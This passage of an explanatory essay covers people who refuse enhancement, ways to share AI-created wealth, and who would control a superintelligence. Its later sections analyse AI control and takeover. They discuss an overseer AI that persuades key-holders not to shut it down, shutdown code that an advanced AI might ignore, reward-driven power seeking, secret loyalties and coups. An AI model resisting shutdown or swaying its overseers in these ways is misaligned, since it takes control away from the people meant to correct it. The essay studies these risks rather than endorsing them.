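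A refuge with such a protector would last only as long as the protector kept its strength and its aims, and the residents could not replace the protector if it changed. Promises of land have failed before when outsiders found something valuable there. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, but prospectors found gold there in the 1870s, and the United States took the land in 1877. Earth would be safer if the people outside had plenty of matter and energy elsewhere.

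Births and departures could also end the refuge. A community of 25,000 that grew by 1 percent a year would reach 8 billion in under 1,300 years, and sooner if its members stopped dying of old age. For the uploaded population, Yudkowsky suggested requiring parents to provide a minimum amount of living space, matter or computing power before creating a new citizen. A similar rule on Earth would limit people's ability to have children.

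Children born in the refuge have not themselves refused enhancement. They would need a real chance to leave as adults and enough education to understand the choice. If 10 percent of each generation left for good and births didn't replace them, about 12 percent of the original number would remain after 20 generations.

### Amodei's opt-out problem

Amodei worries about people who refuse too readily. He compares them to people who reject vaccines, and fears that those least able to make good decisions will turn down technologies that would help them decide better. They would then make even worse decisions about the next offer, and could fall further behind until they became a "dystopian underclass". He doesn't think coercing them is ethical, and would rather improve public understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help.

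His argument assumes that the technology improves people's decisions. Pew Research Center found that only 24 percent of Americans expected widespread use of brain chips to do so, while 31 percent expected worse decisions and 42 percent expected little change. The comparison with vaccines is also imperfect, because an unvaccinated person can infect a neighbor, whereas declining a memory implant mostly affects the person who declines. Someone who refuses an irreversible change can also accept it later.

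Amodei expects the problem to fade, because individuals usually adopt new health and consumer technologies despite loud opposition. He contrasts this with nuclear power, which depends on collective political decisions. But high adoption alone doesn't show why people adopt a technology. Someone may buy a smartphone because she likes it, or because her bank and her child's school no longer deal with people who don't have one. Statistics would likewise not distinguish Ana's acceptance from enthusiasm.

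His worry is strongest for treatments with large benefits unrelated to rank. If someone refuses a safe drug against dementia because of a false rumor, better information could correct the mistake. But a person who understands an enhancement and prefers the mind they have may not be mistaken, though they could still fall behind and need protection.

### Possible remedies

A ban would help if rank were all that mattered, because Ana and Ben would both stay at 0 instead of falling to −2. But if enhancement also brought the benefit of 3, each would end up at 1 without a ban and 0 with one. Sport is the clearest case for a ban, because a race has only one winner however fast the runners are. Milin and colleagues note that sport has an organized system of prohibitions, tests and penalties, while workplaces have nothing comparable. A workplace ban would be harder to justify if, for example, patients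 benefited from a surgeon's better memory.

Bans are also hard to enforce. Testers can look for a drug or an implant, but a child selected as an embryo has ordinary genes that show no trace of the selection. Countries could face the same problem as Ana and Ben, since one that banned enhancement might fall behind one that allowed it. Meyer and colleagues report that about 70 countries don't permit editing embryos to create children, but most of the pressure to break these rules will come only when editing works well.

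If the government paid for everyone's enhancement, people would no longer mistake refusal for poverty, but refusing wouldn't be easier. Ana and Ben would still run the risks, pay through their taxes and gain no advantage over each other. A person who declined a free enhancement might also get less sympathy than one who couldn't afford it.

In a protected community, people would compete only with others who had refused, which would remove the pressure to enhance without banning enhancement elsewhere. A small legal precedent is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The decision protected a way of life, but it also limited the education of children who might later want to leave. Protected communities would do little for people who wanted to refuse enhancement but stay with their enhanced families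 and friends.

Legal rights that don't depend on ability could reduce what people lose by refusing enhancement, wherever they live. Suppose a guaranteed income, secure housing, an equal vote and protection from dismissal reduced the prize from 5 units to 1. If enhancement placed a burden of 2 on each of them and brought no other benefit, Ana and Ben would both refuse and stay at 0. If it brought the benefit of 3, Ben would still accept, but Ana, whose burden is 6, would now do better by refusing, because she would lose 1 unit instead of 3.

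Several US states have already barred employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants, according to Pew Research Center. Under such a law, an employer could still promote only those who had volunteered, so workers would also need protection against discrimination. That protection would be difficult to provide where ability really matters, since a hospital has good reason to prefer the surgeon who makes fewer mistakes.

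Legal standards can also shift as the population changes. Courts often judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done. If nine in ten drivers were enhanced, a court might find an unenhanced driver negligent for reacting at normal human speed. Legislators could prevent this by setting a fixed threshold, like the one doctors use to assess a patient's capacity to consent.

Rights can't guarantee that people who refuse enhancement will have respect or company. In a survey reported by UPI (2016), 63 percent of Americans expected enhanced people to feel superior to everyone else. Someone who refuses might keep her home and her vote but find that her friends have lost interest in talking to her. She might also be unable to follow debates about the issues she votes on, and would then need advisers she could trust.

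## Who would receive the benefits

People who refused enhancement would still want the medicines and cheap goods that a superintelligence could provide. In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined that every living person could claim an equal share of the Solar System. In 2003, Bostrom wrote that if the benefits were vast enough, how people divided them might matter less than whether everyone got a significant share.

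### Equal shares and tiny ones

Yudkowsky put each person's share of the solar system at one six-billionth, since about six billion people were then alive. With today's 8.2 billion people, and leaving out the Sun, each share would have about the mass of a rocky asteroid 60 kilometers across, though most of it would be hydrogen and helium from Jupiter and Saturn. He dismissed the fear that only the rich would benefit, arguing that a friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology wouldn't care how much money anyone had. He was assuming that such a machine would take charge very quickly. So far AI has improved over years, and companies sell access to it, so money still affects who benefits.

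Bostrom's argument doesn't require everyone to get an equal share. A person's income, as a multiple of today's average, is s × G / N, where s is the person's income as a fraction of an equal share, G is how many times larger the economy has become, and N is how many times larger the population has become.

| Fraction of an equal share (s) | Economy (G) | Population (N) | Income compared with today's average |
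|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10,000 times larger | Unchanged | 100 times |
| 1 percent | 10 times larger | Unchanged | One tenth |
| 1 percent | 10,000 times larger | 10,000 times larger | One hundredth |
| Nothing | Any size | Any size | Nothing |

World output per person is now about $15,000 a year, so the person in the top row would receive $1.5 million. Bostrom is right that this could pay for a very good life. But the argument depends on enormous growth, and some versions need more than others. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* suggests that 0.00001 percent of future output might give everyone $40,000 a year. That would require an economy about 27 million times its present size. In an economy 10,000 times larger than today's, the same income would take about 0.03 percent of output, still a very small share.

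A tiny share doesn't help with positional goods. People with $150 million would outbid someone with $1.5 million a year for a seafront apartment. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that many people would dislike a future in which a few immortal trillionaires controlled most of the universe's resources, even if a little redistribution let the poor live like kings.

The most serious problem is that a person with no way to enforce a claim might receive nothing, however rich everyone else became. Bostrom proposed giving the superintelligence the goal of helping everyone, but each person's share would then depend on its makers choosing that goal.

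### Minds that copy themselves

Bostrom also noted that once an artificial mind or an upload exists, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. Suppose resources grow to a billion times what people need, everyone uploads, and every upload, including each copy, makes one copy of itself a day. After 30 days there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, minds for each original person, and the surplus is gone. Doubling the resources would delay this by one day.

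If society divided everything equally again each time a new mind appeared, one person could claim a growing share by copying themselves. If that person and their copies doubled in number every day and nobody else copied themselves, they would outnumber the rest of humanity after 33 days and own more than half of everything. Settling space wouldn't solve the problem for long. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume that spacecraft can reach grows at most with the cube of time. That volume would grow at most eightfold between year 10 and year 20, while the number of minds, doubling daily, would grow eightfold in three days.

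Yudkowsky, who traced the problem to Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, suggested dividing the Solar System only once, among the people alive at the time. After that, people who copied themselves would have to support the copies from their own property. He wanted parents to give each new citizen a minimum, which might be enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the universe ends, or until mining probes return from Alpha Centauri.

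Someone who owned 1,000 of these minimums could create at most 999 other minds. This would keep copying from causing poverty, but it would make the right to have children depend on wealth, and someone left with only their own minimum could have none. If each parent had one child and gave it half of what they owned, a family that began with 1,000 minimums would have fewer than two after nine generations, and the next parent could not afford a child. People born after the division would be entitled to the minimum but not to an equal share, and anything more would be up to their parents.

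The rule would also be hard to enforce. Yudkowsky's overseer could notice a new mind on any computer, but a human government would have to search private machines to do the same. He offered the rule only to show that the problem could be solved, and acknowledged that computing power might be plentiful enough to make the rule unnecessary.

### Income without wages

If no machine distributes shares of the Solar System, people's incomes will depend on what they own and what they can sell, which for most people is their work. According to a December 2026 article in the International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which put the year on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The share had been falling since the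 1970s, so modern AI can't explain most of the decline.

Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* how it could fall much further. As long as machines need workers, having more machines makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable. They compare owners of capital to people who own the only oases in a desert. If the owners dig so many new oases that the desert becomes a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they earn less than before.

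Robots that could do every job would stay valuable no matter how many were built. Owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 percent after full automation. But if people remained essential to some important work, wages could rise sharply and labor's share of income might even grow.

Capital is far less evenly spread than wages. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and their homes aren't used to make robots or chips.

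Wealthy people also tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies closed to small savers. Suppose one family has ten times as much capital as another, and its capital grows by 25 percent a year while the other's grows by 20 percent. After 50 years the poorer family is about 9,100 times richer than when it started, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 9 percent to 1.3 percent. The poorer family lives very well, which fits Bostrom's argument, but a family that began with no capital would still have none.

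Growth would make it cheap to help that family. If the US economy grew tenfold and nobody earned a wage, a tax of about 5 percent of national income would replace everything employees earn today. The difficulty would be getting the owners to keep paying the tax.

### Cash or capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares how much control different proposals for sharing the income from capital would give people over the capital itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do the work people do.

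| Proposal | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from owners | None |
| Basic income | Regular cash from the government | Their vote in elections |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | Their vote, and the state's power as a shareholder |
| Basic capital | Shares of their own | Their own votes as shareholders |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and a device that can stop some of the machines | Direct control of some machines |

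A basic income is simple and lets people spend the money as they like. But workers today can strike if owners or governments treat them badly, and people whose labor was worthless would lose that power. Kill switches would let them stop the machines instead. Trammell and Ho include this idea mainly to show how far control could go, and they acknowledge that fitting vital equipment with devices that can destroy it would be immensely dangerous.

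They also think the fear of losing a basic income may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labor the market doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. This is evidence that transfers can last, but most retired people once worked and paid taxes, and working voters expect to grow old themselves. People who had never been able to work would not have contributed in that way, and working voters would not expect to end up in their position.

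People who wanted more security could use a cash income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide capital instead. People might save too little, concentrated ownership could harm everyone else, and one large fund might invest better than millions of small savers. Alaska and Norway already have public funds. Alaska's paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, while Norway's was worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per resident. Norway aims to spend about 3 percent of its fund a year, or around $10,000 a person. Most countries have no comparable fund and would have to acquire ownership of AI companies through purchases or taxes.

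Leaders of AI companies have moved toward such ideas. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Sam Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and favors public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", while Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income". An allotment of computing power would have to be a share of the total, because a fixed number of chips would lose value as better ones appeared. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, public wealth funds and shared ownership as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, though the company is less sure how to respond to that than to milder disruption.

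In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies on whether each protects people's welfare and democratic power, whether governments could carry it out, and whether it would still work if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Their essay appears on the DeepMind Institute's website. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), Google DeepMind launched the institute in September 2026, and the institute doesn't speak officially for Google.

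A Google DeepMind paper with the same title assesses 24 policies and recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. Suppose such a tax guarantees everyone $20,000 a year and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $20,000 would get $10,000, and someone who earns $40,000 or more would get nothing. The policy costs little while most people have good jobs and expands automatically if they lose them, so governments don't have to predict what AI will do. If all wages disappeared, it would become a basic income and have the same weakness. The paper's assessments come from an automated evaluation, not from trials of the policies.

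### Taxes and company pledges

All the public policies need money, and governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect this to change in two stages. First, when labor loses its value, governments would rely mainly on taxing what people buy. Later, if most of the economy's output goes to building and running more machines, human spending would become too small a part of the economy, and the main tax would have to fall on capital.

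A tax on capital slows growth because it leaves owners less to reinvest. In the automated economy from the earlier example, where capital yields 50 percent a year and owners reinvest 60 percent of their income, output grows by 30 percent a year. A 10 percent tax on that income lowers growth to 27 percent if the government spends the money on people instead of new machines. After 20 years the economy is 37 percent smaller than it would have been without the tax. But it is still 119 times its original size, and the tax brings in nearly 12 times as much as the whole economy produced at the start. People who own no capital would be far better off with the tax.

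Owners might move their capital to a country that doesn't tax it. Trammell and Patel therefore conclude that only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became more generous than they have ever been. A tax on computing power would be easier to collect at first, because few companies make advanced chips and data centers are hard to hide. But a hospital would pay as much tax as an advertiser for the same computation, and the tax would miss the profits from robots, land and mines.

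Some taxes would slow automation. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens, 2026) describes a paper in which Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue that firms can be caught in an automation race that hurts them all. A firm that replaces a worker saves the whole wage, but other firms bear most of the sales lost when that worker stops spending. A tax could make each firm pay for this damage. It might help during a rapid loss of jobs, but it would delay the cheap goods that automation is supposed to bring.

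*Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Amodei also wants insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. He argues that rapid growth should create the necessary tax base. Growth probably would create one, but mostly in the countries where the AI companies are.

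Companies could also promise to share their profits worldwide. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms commit, before they become enormously rich, to giving away part of any profits above a certain share of world output. Signing costs a firm little while such profits look unlikely. Suppose a firm pledges 1 percent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of profits above that. If it earned 5 percent of world output, or about $6 trillion a year, it would give away around $970 billion, or $118 for each person on Earth. That would raise incomes in the very poorest countries by about a fifth, but it could not replace an American's wages.

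Pledges are also only as strong as the contracts behind them. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit. A 2025 restructuring removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 percent, which could be worth a great deal but isn't what OpenAI originally promised. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but they will decide who receives it, so nobody else has a claim to the money.

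### How long medicines take to reach poor countries

A cure can exist for years before most of the people who need it can get it.

| Medicine | First available in rich countries | Access in poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Combination treatment for HIV | 1996 | At the end of 2003, about 2 percent of those who needed it in sub-Saharan Africa received it |
| Pneumococcal conjugate vaccine | 2000 | The first low-income countries introduced it in 2009 |
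| COVID vaccines | December 2020 | A year later, under 10 percent of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries |
| Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV | June 2025 | The first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025 |

Price was a large part of the problem with HIV treatment, which cost over $10,000 a year until the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered it for $350 in 2001. By 2024, 31.6 million people were receiving treatment. But a low price wasn't enough in South Africa, where the government resisted providing the drugs. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. A superintelligence could have invented a cheaper drug, but forcing South Africa's government to distribute it would have meant taking power away from that government.

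Lenacapavir shows that the delay can shrink to months when donors and manufacturers plan for it. But the first shipments were small, and it can still take years to get from a first delivery to treatment for everyone. AI might help by designing medicines that are easier to distribute. A single injection that survives tropical heat would need fewer nurses and refrigerators than a series that must be kept cold.

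Amodei wrote in 2024 that he was less confident AI could reduce poverty and inequality than that it could invent new technologies, because economies depend so much on human institutions and choices. Corruption, for example, can make a good plan fail. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries, which would make their economies about six times as large in ten years. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

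Trammell and Patel give a reason the spread of technology might help poor countries less than it has in the past. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and know-how that made their workers much more productive. Once machines can do all the work, having many workers is no longer an advantage, and a country's income depends mostly on how much capital it already has. Countries with important natural resources could still attract investment, as the Gulf states have attracted American data centers.

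Both forecasts could be right at different times. A farmer in Malawi could benefit from better seeds and free medical advice within a few years, long before machines can do every job. If full automation later arrived, Malawi would have cheap technology but own little of the world's capital. National basic incomes would not solve this, because US taxes would pay for American incomes. Malawians would need a claim on wealth in other countries.

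### Whether an early lead in enhancement would last

Enhancement might also reach rich people first. Suppose a new enhancement doubles some useful ability every five years, and one group always gets each enhancement ten years before another.

| Year | Early group's ability | Late group's ability | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
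| 30 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 48 |

The early group stays four times as capable, while the absolute difference keeps growing. If biology set a limit at 16, both groups would be equal by year 30. If greater ability let the early group invent the next enhancement sooner and keep it to themselves, the ratio would grow too, which would be an intelligence explosion among people. This is less likely if a superintelligence does the research, because enhanced people could add little to its work.

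The gains from embryo selection would build up more slowly, and marriage to people outside the group could limit them. Suppose selection adds 5 IQ points in each generation and the genetic effects add up. If families who use it marry only each other, their children are 20 points ahead after four generations. If they always marry people whose families haven't used it, each child inherits only half of the earlier gain, so the lead is about 9 points after four generations and never exceeds 10. A lasting genetic elite would therefore require families to use selection for generations and avoid marrying outsiders.

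A temporary lead in ability could still become a permanent lead in wealth. People enhanced ten years before everyone else might earn more during those years, buy shares and pass them on. This would matter most while human work still paid well. Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to make investment decisions after full automation, so greater intelligence would give someone with no capital little chance of overtaking a person who had a lot of it.

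Waiting has some advantages too. Early users would take the greatest risks and pay the highest prices, and later users could learn from their mistakes. A ten-year wait for a memory implant might do little lasting harm if the early users couldn't turn their lead into property or special rights, but the same wait for a treatment for aging would be much worse because many people would die before getting it.

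## Who would control the superintelligence

Someone would have to enforce equal shares of the Solar System, a guaranteed income and a refuge for people who decline enhancement. In the Sysop scenario, one friendly superintelligence would do this for everyone. Yudkowsky knew some people would hate the idea, and he defended it by describing what might happen without a single overseer.

### The case for one overseer

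Yudkowsky took the alternative from *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people are uploads. They live in independent communities called polises, each of which runs on a computer perhaps a few meters across and holds trillions of minds. Everyone is free, immortal and rich, and the polises are at peace. Yudkowsky doubted that the peace would last, because one aggressor could start a war.

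Whether the aggressor would win depends on whether attack or defense is stronger once technology reaches its limits. Attack became stronger in the twentieth century, when nobody could build a shield that would survive a direct nuclear hit. Perfect defenses might one day be possible, and then no polis could conquer another. But a ruler could then torture trillions of minds inside a polis, and nobody could break in to stop it. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis" and considered it a worse moral problem than war.

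A Sysop would prevent both, because every polis would run on top of it. Someone who disliked interference could still do anything else with the matter they owned, but would get an error message if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house.

Without a Sysop, the danger grows with the number of superintelligences. If each has a 1 percent chance of being malign, independently of the others, the probability that 100 of them are all benign is 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

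### A single point of failure

If a single overseer turned out to be malign, though, nobody would be left to oppose it. The table compares one overseer for all of humanity with 100 superintelligences each looking after 1 percent, assuming that every superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of being malign. "Attack wins" means that one malign system can destroy everyone, and "defense wins" means that it can harm only the people in its care.

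| Arrangement | Chance that everyone is lost | Average share of humanity lost |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 100, attack wins, independent failures | 63 percent | 63 percent |
| 100, defense wins, independent failures | Practically zero | 1 percent |
| 100, either wins, all fail together or not at all | 1 percent | 1 percent |

If attack beats defense and failures are independent, one overseer is so much safer that people should prefer it even if it had a 50 percent chance of being malign. If defense beats attack, humanity is more likely to survive with many superintelligences. The average loss is the same, but most people will almost certainly be unharmed. There is still a 63 percent chance of at least one hell polis, and its ruler could create far more victims than the 1 percent of humanity it started with.

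Having many systems makes no difference if they all fail together. Real failures would probably be partly correlated. AI companies use similar training methods and much of the same text, so a flaw in one system may well appear in the others, but the systems have different owners who want different things from them.

The table leaves out alliances. If 99 benign superintelligences could combine against one aggressor, the aggressor would have to be stronger than all of them together to win. An alliance that could also search every polis for victims would itself be an overseer, though its members could outvote one another.

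It also assumes that a single overseer would be as likely to fail as any other superintelligence. The overseer's makers might take more care, since everything would depend on it. But they would have only one attempt and could not learn from the failure of someone else's system.

Yudkowsky left the choice between one overseer and many civilizations to the AI. He did not share the general fear that power corrupts. He thought people abuse power because doing so gave their ancestors more descendants, and that a mind without that history need not have the same tendency.

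But evolution may not be the only process that makes minds seek power. Companies now train AI partly by rewarding it for high scores, and an AI with more power over the scoring would usually get higher scores. A mind with no desire for power could also be mistaken about what is good for people. If people rely on the AI to decide whether a single overseer is safe, they are already trusting a system whose reliability is in doubt.

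### Sparrow's objection

One objection to a Sysop applies even if it works as intended. The Australian philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a superintelligence that always treated people well would make them unfree. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarked that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

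He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. One party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests as the other judges them. Suppose a Sysop lets a woman live exactly as she likes for 500 years. She is free if liberty means only that nobody interferes, but on Pettit's account she isn't, because the Sysop could have stopped her at any moment without having to answer to her.

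Laws in a well-run democracy interfere with people constantly, but they need not dominate anyone. Citizens can challenge a law in public, and if the government can't convince them, they can remove it. Pettit suggests a practical test for domination: whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would struggle to plan while wondering how it might react.

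Defenders of friendly AI could answer that it would never want to act against people's interests. Sparrow objects that it could still harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if the AI could not harm them, presumably because its design kept it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence this way, and he thinks fixed aims would be dangerous if the machine's idea of people's interests later differed from their own.

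The objection applies equally to a world without a Sysop. A hundred independent superintelligences would give people a hundred possible masters, and an unenhanced person would also be at the mercy of any unrestrained enhanced neighbor. Sparrow therefore concludes that people have a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence, and he doesn't recommend having more superintelligences.

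People also care about things other than avoiding domination. A woman dying of cancer might gladly accept a powerful protector that could cure her. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to agree to become an AI's pets, but he wants them to see this prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

### An overseer that withdraws

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a less permanent overseer. A beneficial superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, then fade into the background, as silent as the laws of nature once were, and finally vanish when nobody needed it. He denied that this would be a god ruling over everyone, unless one also says that a malevolent god already rules people by making them age and die.

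The comparison with nature answers part of Sparrow's objection. Gravity does not dominate anyone, because it cannot choose to act differently. An overseer that became a fixed rule would be similar. But one that went unnoticed while keeping its ability to intervene would still dominate people, because domination in Pettit's account depends on what the powerful can do, even if they rarely do it.

If the overseer vanished, its domination would end, but it would choose when. The aggressors and hell polises it had prevented might then return, unless it left behind good defenses or people who had become able to handle such threats. Yudkowsky offered this idea of a vanishing overseer only as his own picture of a good outcome. He wanted the machine to follow humanity's extrapolated volition instead, so the overseer might never leave.

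The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky, objected in the comments that many people would regard an attempt to build such an AI as an act of war against them, even if its values were superior. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into equal shares differs from someone who seizes all of it. This defends the aim, but whoever divides the pie must first control it, and most of humanity would have had no say in who that was.

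### Whether people could take the power back

An authority that people could revoke would come closer to meeting Sparrow's objection. Suppose the overseer's mandate expired every ten years unless a majority voted to renew it. People could then contest its decisions and remove it, as they can a government. But the vote would protect people only if the overseer couldn't control the result. A superintelligence could be much more persuasive than today's chatbots, which can already change people's views in a few minutes.

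Somebody would also have to be able to enforce the result, and Yudkowsky's own design work shows how difficult that is. In 2001 he proposed a counter for the improvements an AI made to itself without human supervision. The AI would aim to stop improving at 50,000, and to save its state and shut down at 51,000. If it had done neither by 51,050, separate code would shut it down. But he wrote that "beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative." He thought the shutdown code would work only on a fairly immature AI, because a more advanced one would notice the code and might not go along with it unless it agreed with the reason for it.

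If an off switch works only with the machine's cooperation, people depend on its goodwill. An overseer strong enough to stop any aggressor can probably also stop people from switching it off. But if people can switch the overseer off, an aggressor might do so too.

Dividing control among several people would protect it well against outsiders but hardly at all against the overseer's own persuasion. Suppose five people hold keys, and any three can shut the overseer down. If an aggressor has a 5 percent chance of corrupting each key-holder, independently, its chance of getting three keys is only about 0.1 percent. But if the overseer wants to stay in power and has a 90 percent chance of persuading each key-holder to keep it, it has a 99 percent chance of persuading at least three, which leaves too few to shut it down.

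Revocable authority would therefore answer Sparrow's objection only if the overseer lacked some ability it would need to resist revocation. For example, it might depend on power stations that people run, or on other AI systems that have different makers and could shut it down. Greater dependence would make it less like a Sysop.

### A growing AI or a static guardian

Goertzel described an overseer of this weaker kind in 2004, along with its opposite. He called the two "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother".

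The AI Buddha would rewrite itself repeatedly and become superintelligent, guided by the principle of maximizing happiness, growth and choice. If two beings' choices conflicted, it would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall. A person who wanted to keep a piece of land might therefore lose it to a machine mind that could do more with it. Goertzel thought abstract principles like this one were more likely to survive repeated rewriting than specific rules such as "Be nice to humans". He presented this as an intuition that researchers should test on simple self-modifying systems.

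The AI Big Brother would be only somewhat smarter than people and would try to keep itself and the human condition much as they are. It could still reduce disease and hunger. Goertzel considered it much easier to build, because nobody would have to ensure that its aims survived endless self-improvement. It would not need to be independent and would rely on people for its survival, so they might be able to remove it.

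The guardian's main task would be to use surveillance to stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. Goertzel suggested that it might scan everyone's brain in real time for plans to build self-modifying AI, and in extreme cases alter the brains of researchers who rebelled. It would interfere far more than the nearly invisible Sysop and leave people much less privacy, though they would have more power to remove it.

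It would also have to limit enhancement, because one of its duties would be to prevent the creation of minds that rivaled its own. If it were only somewhat smarter than people, this would rule out a large increase in anyone's intelligence. Goertzel imagined that it would relax such limits slowly, and only if it and the vast majority of people agreed. A person who wanted a radically better mind would then need almost everyone else's consent.

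Goertzel preferred the Buddha, though he considered it riskier. He wanted researchers to study less capable systems first, discuss the results with the public, and build the guardian if self-improving AI turned out to be too dangerous. His main worry about the guardian was that some power bloc would most likely build it to serve its own interests.

### Control by a few people

An aligned superintelligence could serve a small group instead of everyone. Hibbard (2003) criticized Yudkowsky's institute on this point in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had expected any regulations Congress enforced to be unworkable, and hoped that the most advanced projects would have researchers bright enough to make AI friendly. Hibbard answered that the most powerful AI would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the companies and governments that owned them would choose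 its values, not the researchers. He expected companies to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power.

Hibbard was right about the owners. A few large companies now build the most capable systems, and in May 2026 eight AI companies agreed to put theirs on the US military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). As a remedy, Hibbard proposed a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, backed by a strong public movement. This would work only if the public controlled the government, which would also be seeking power through AI.

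Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) studied in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group might use AI to seize a state. Leaders who take power illegally have always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and those people can refuse. AI systems that could do the same work would remove this check. The report identifies three dangers:

- Leaders could replace people with AI that is loyal to them personally.
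- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others later use, including in the army.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, for tasks such as planning and hacking.

Illegal orders could be much more likely to be carried out if they no longer depended on human cooperation. If an order needs 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.6 percent. If the order instead needs 100 robots running copies of the same program, and that program has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 95 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the actual difference would be smaller.

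The report recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect it for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest systems. Training AI to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide. But the system would then sometimes disobey its owner, so developers would have to decide exactly which orders it should refuse.

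People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government funded by income tax needs productive citizens, so it has a reason to educate and listen to them. If most of its revenue came from taxes on a few AI companies, it would have less reason to do either. The effects would reinforce each other, because richer companies could buy more political influence and use it to obtain rules that let them replace more people.

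Each step in handing decisions to AI might look sensible. A company that kept a human manager would lose business to one that didn't, and a minister who ignored AI advice would make worse decisions than a rival who followed it. People could lose influence this way even if every system did exactly what its user asked. Critics can reply that people would still have votes and property, and that a well-aligned adviser would warn them if they were losing influence. The adviser probably would, but a company that acted on the warning when its rivals didn't would still fall behind. People would need common rules, adopted while governments still needed their support.

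### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies work together to lead in AI. He saw no reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. Under his plan, which he called an "entente", a group of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The group would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer.

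The strongest argument for the plan is that somebody is likely to be ahead when very powerful AI arrives, and most people in democracies would prefer that the leader not be a dictator. A clear lead could also give the coalition time to make its systems safe before a rival caught up.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build. If the winner's AI escapes control, it doesn't matter which country was ahead. A two-year lead helps only if the leader is willing to spend it on safety, and a government that fears losing its lead will be tempted not to.

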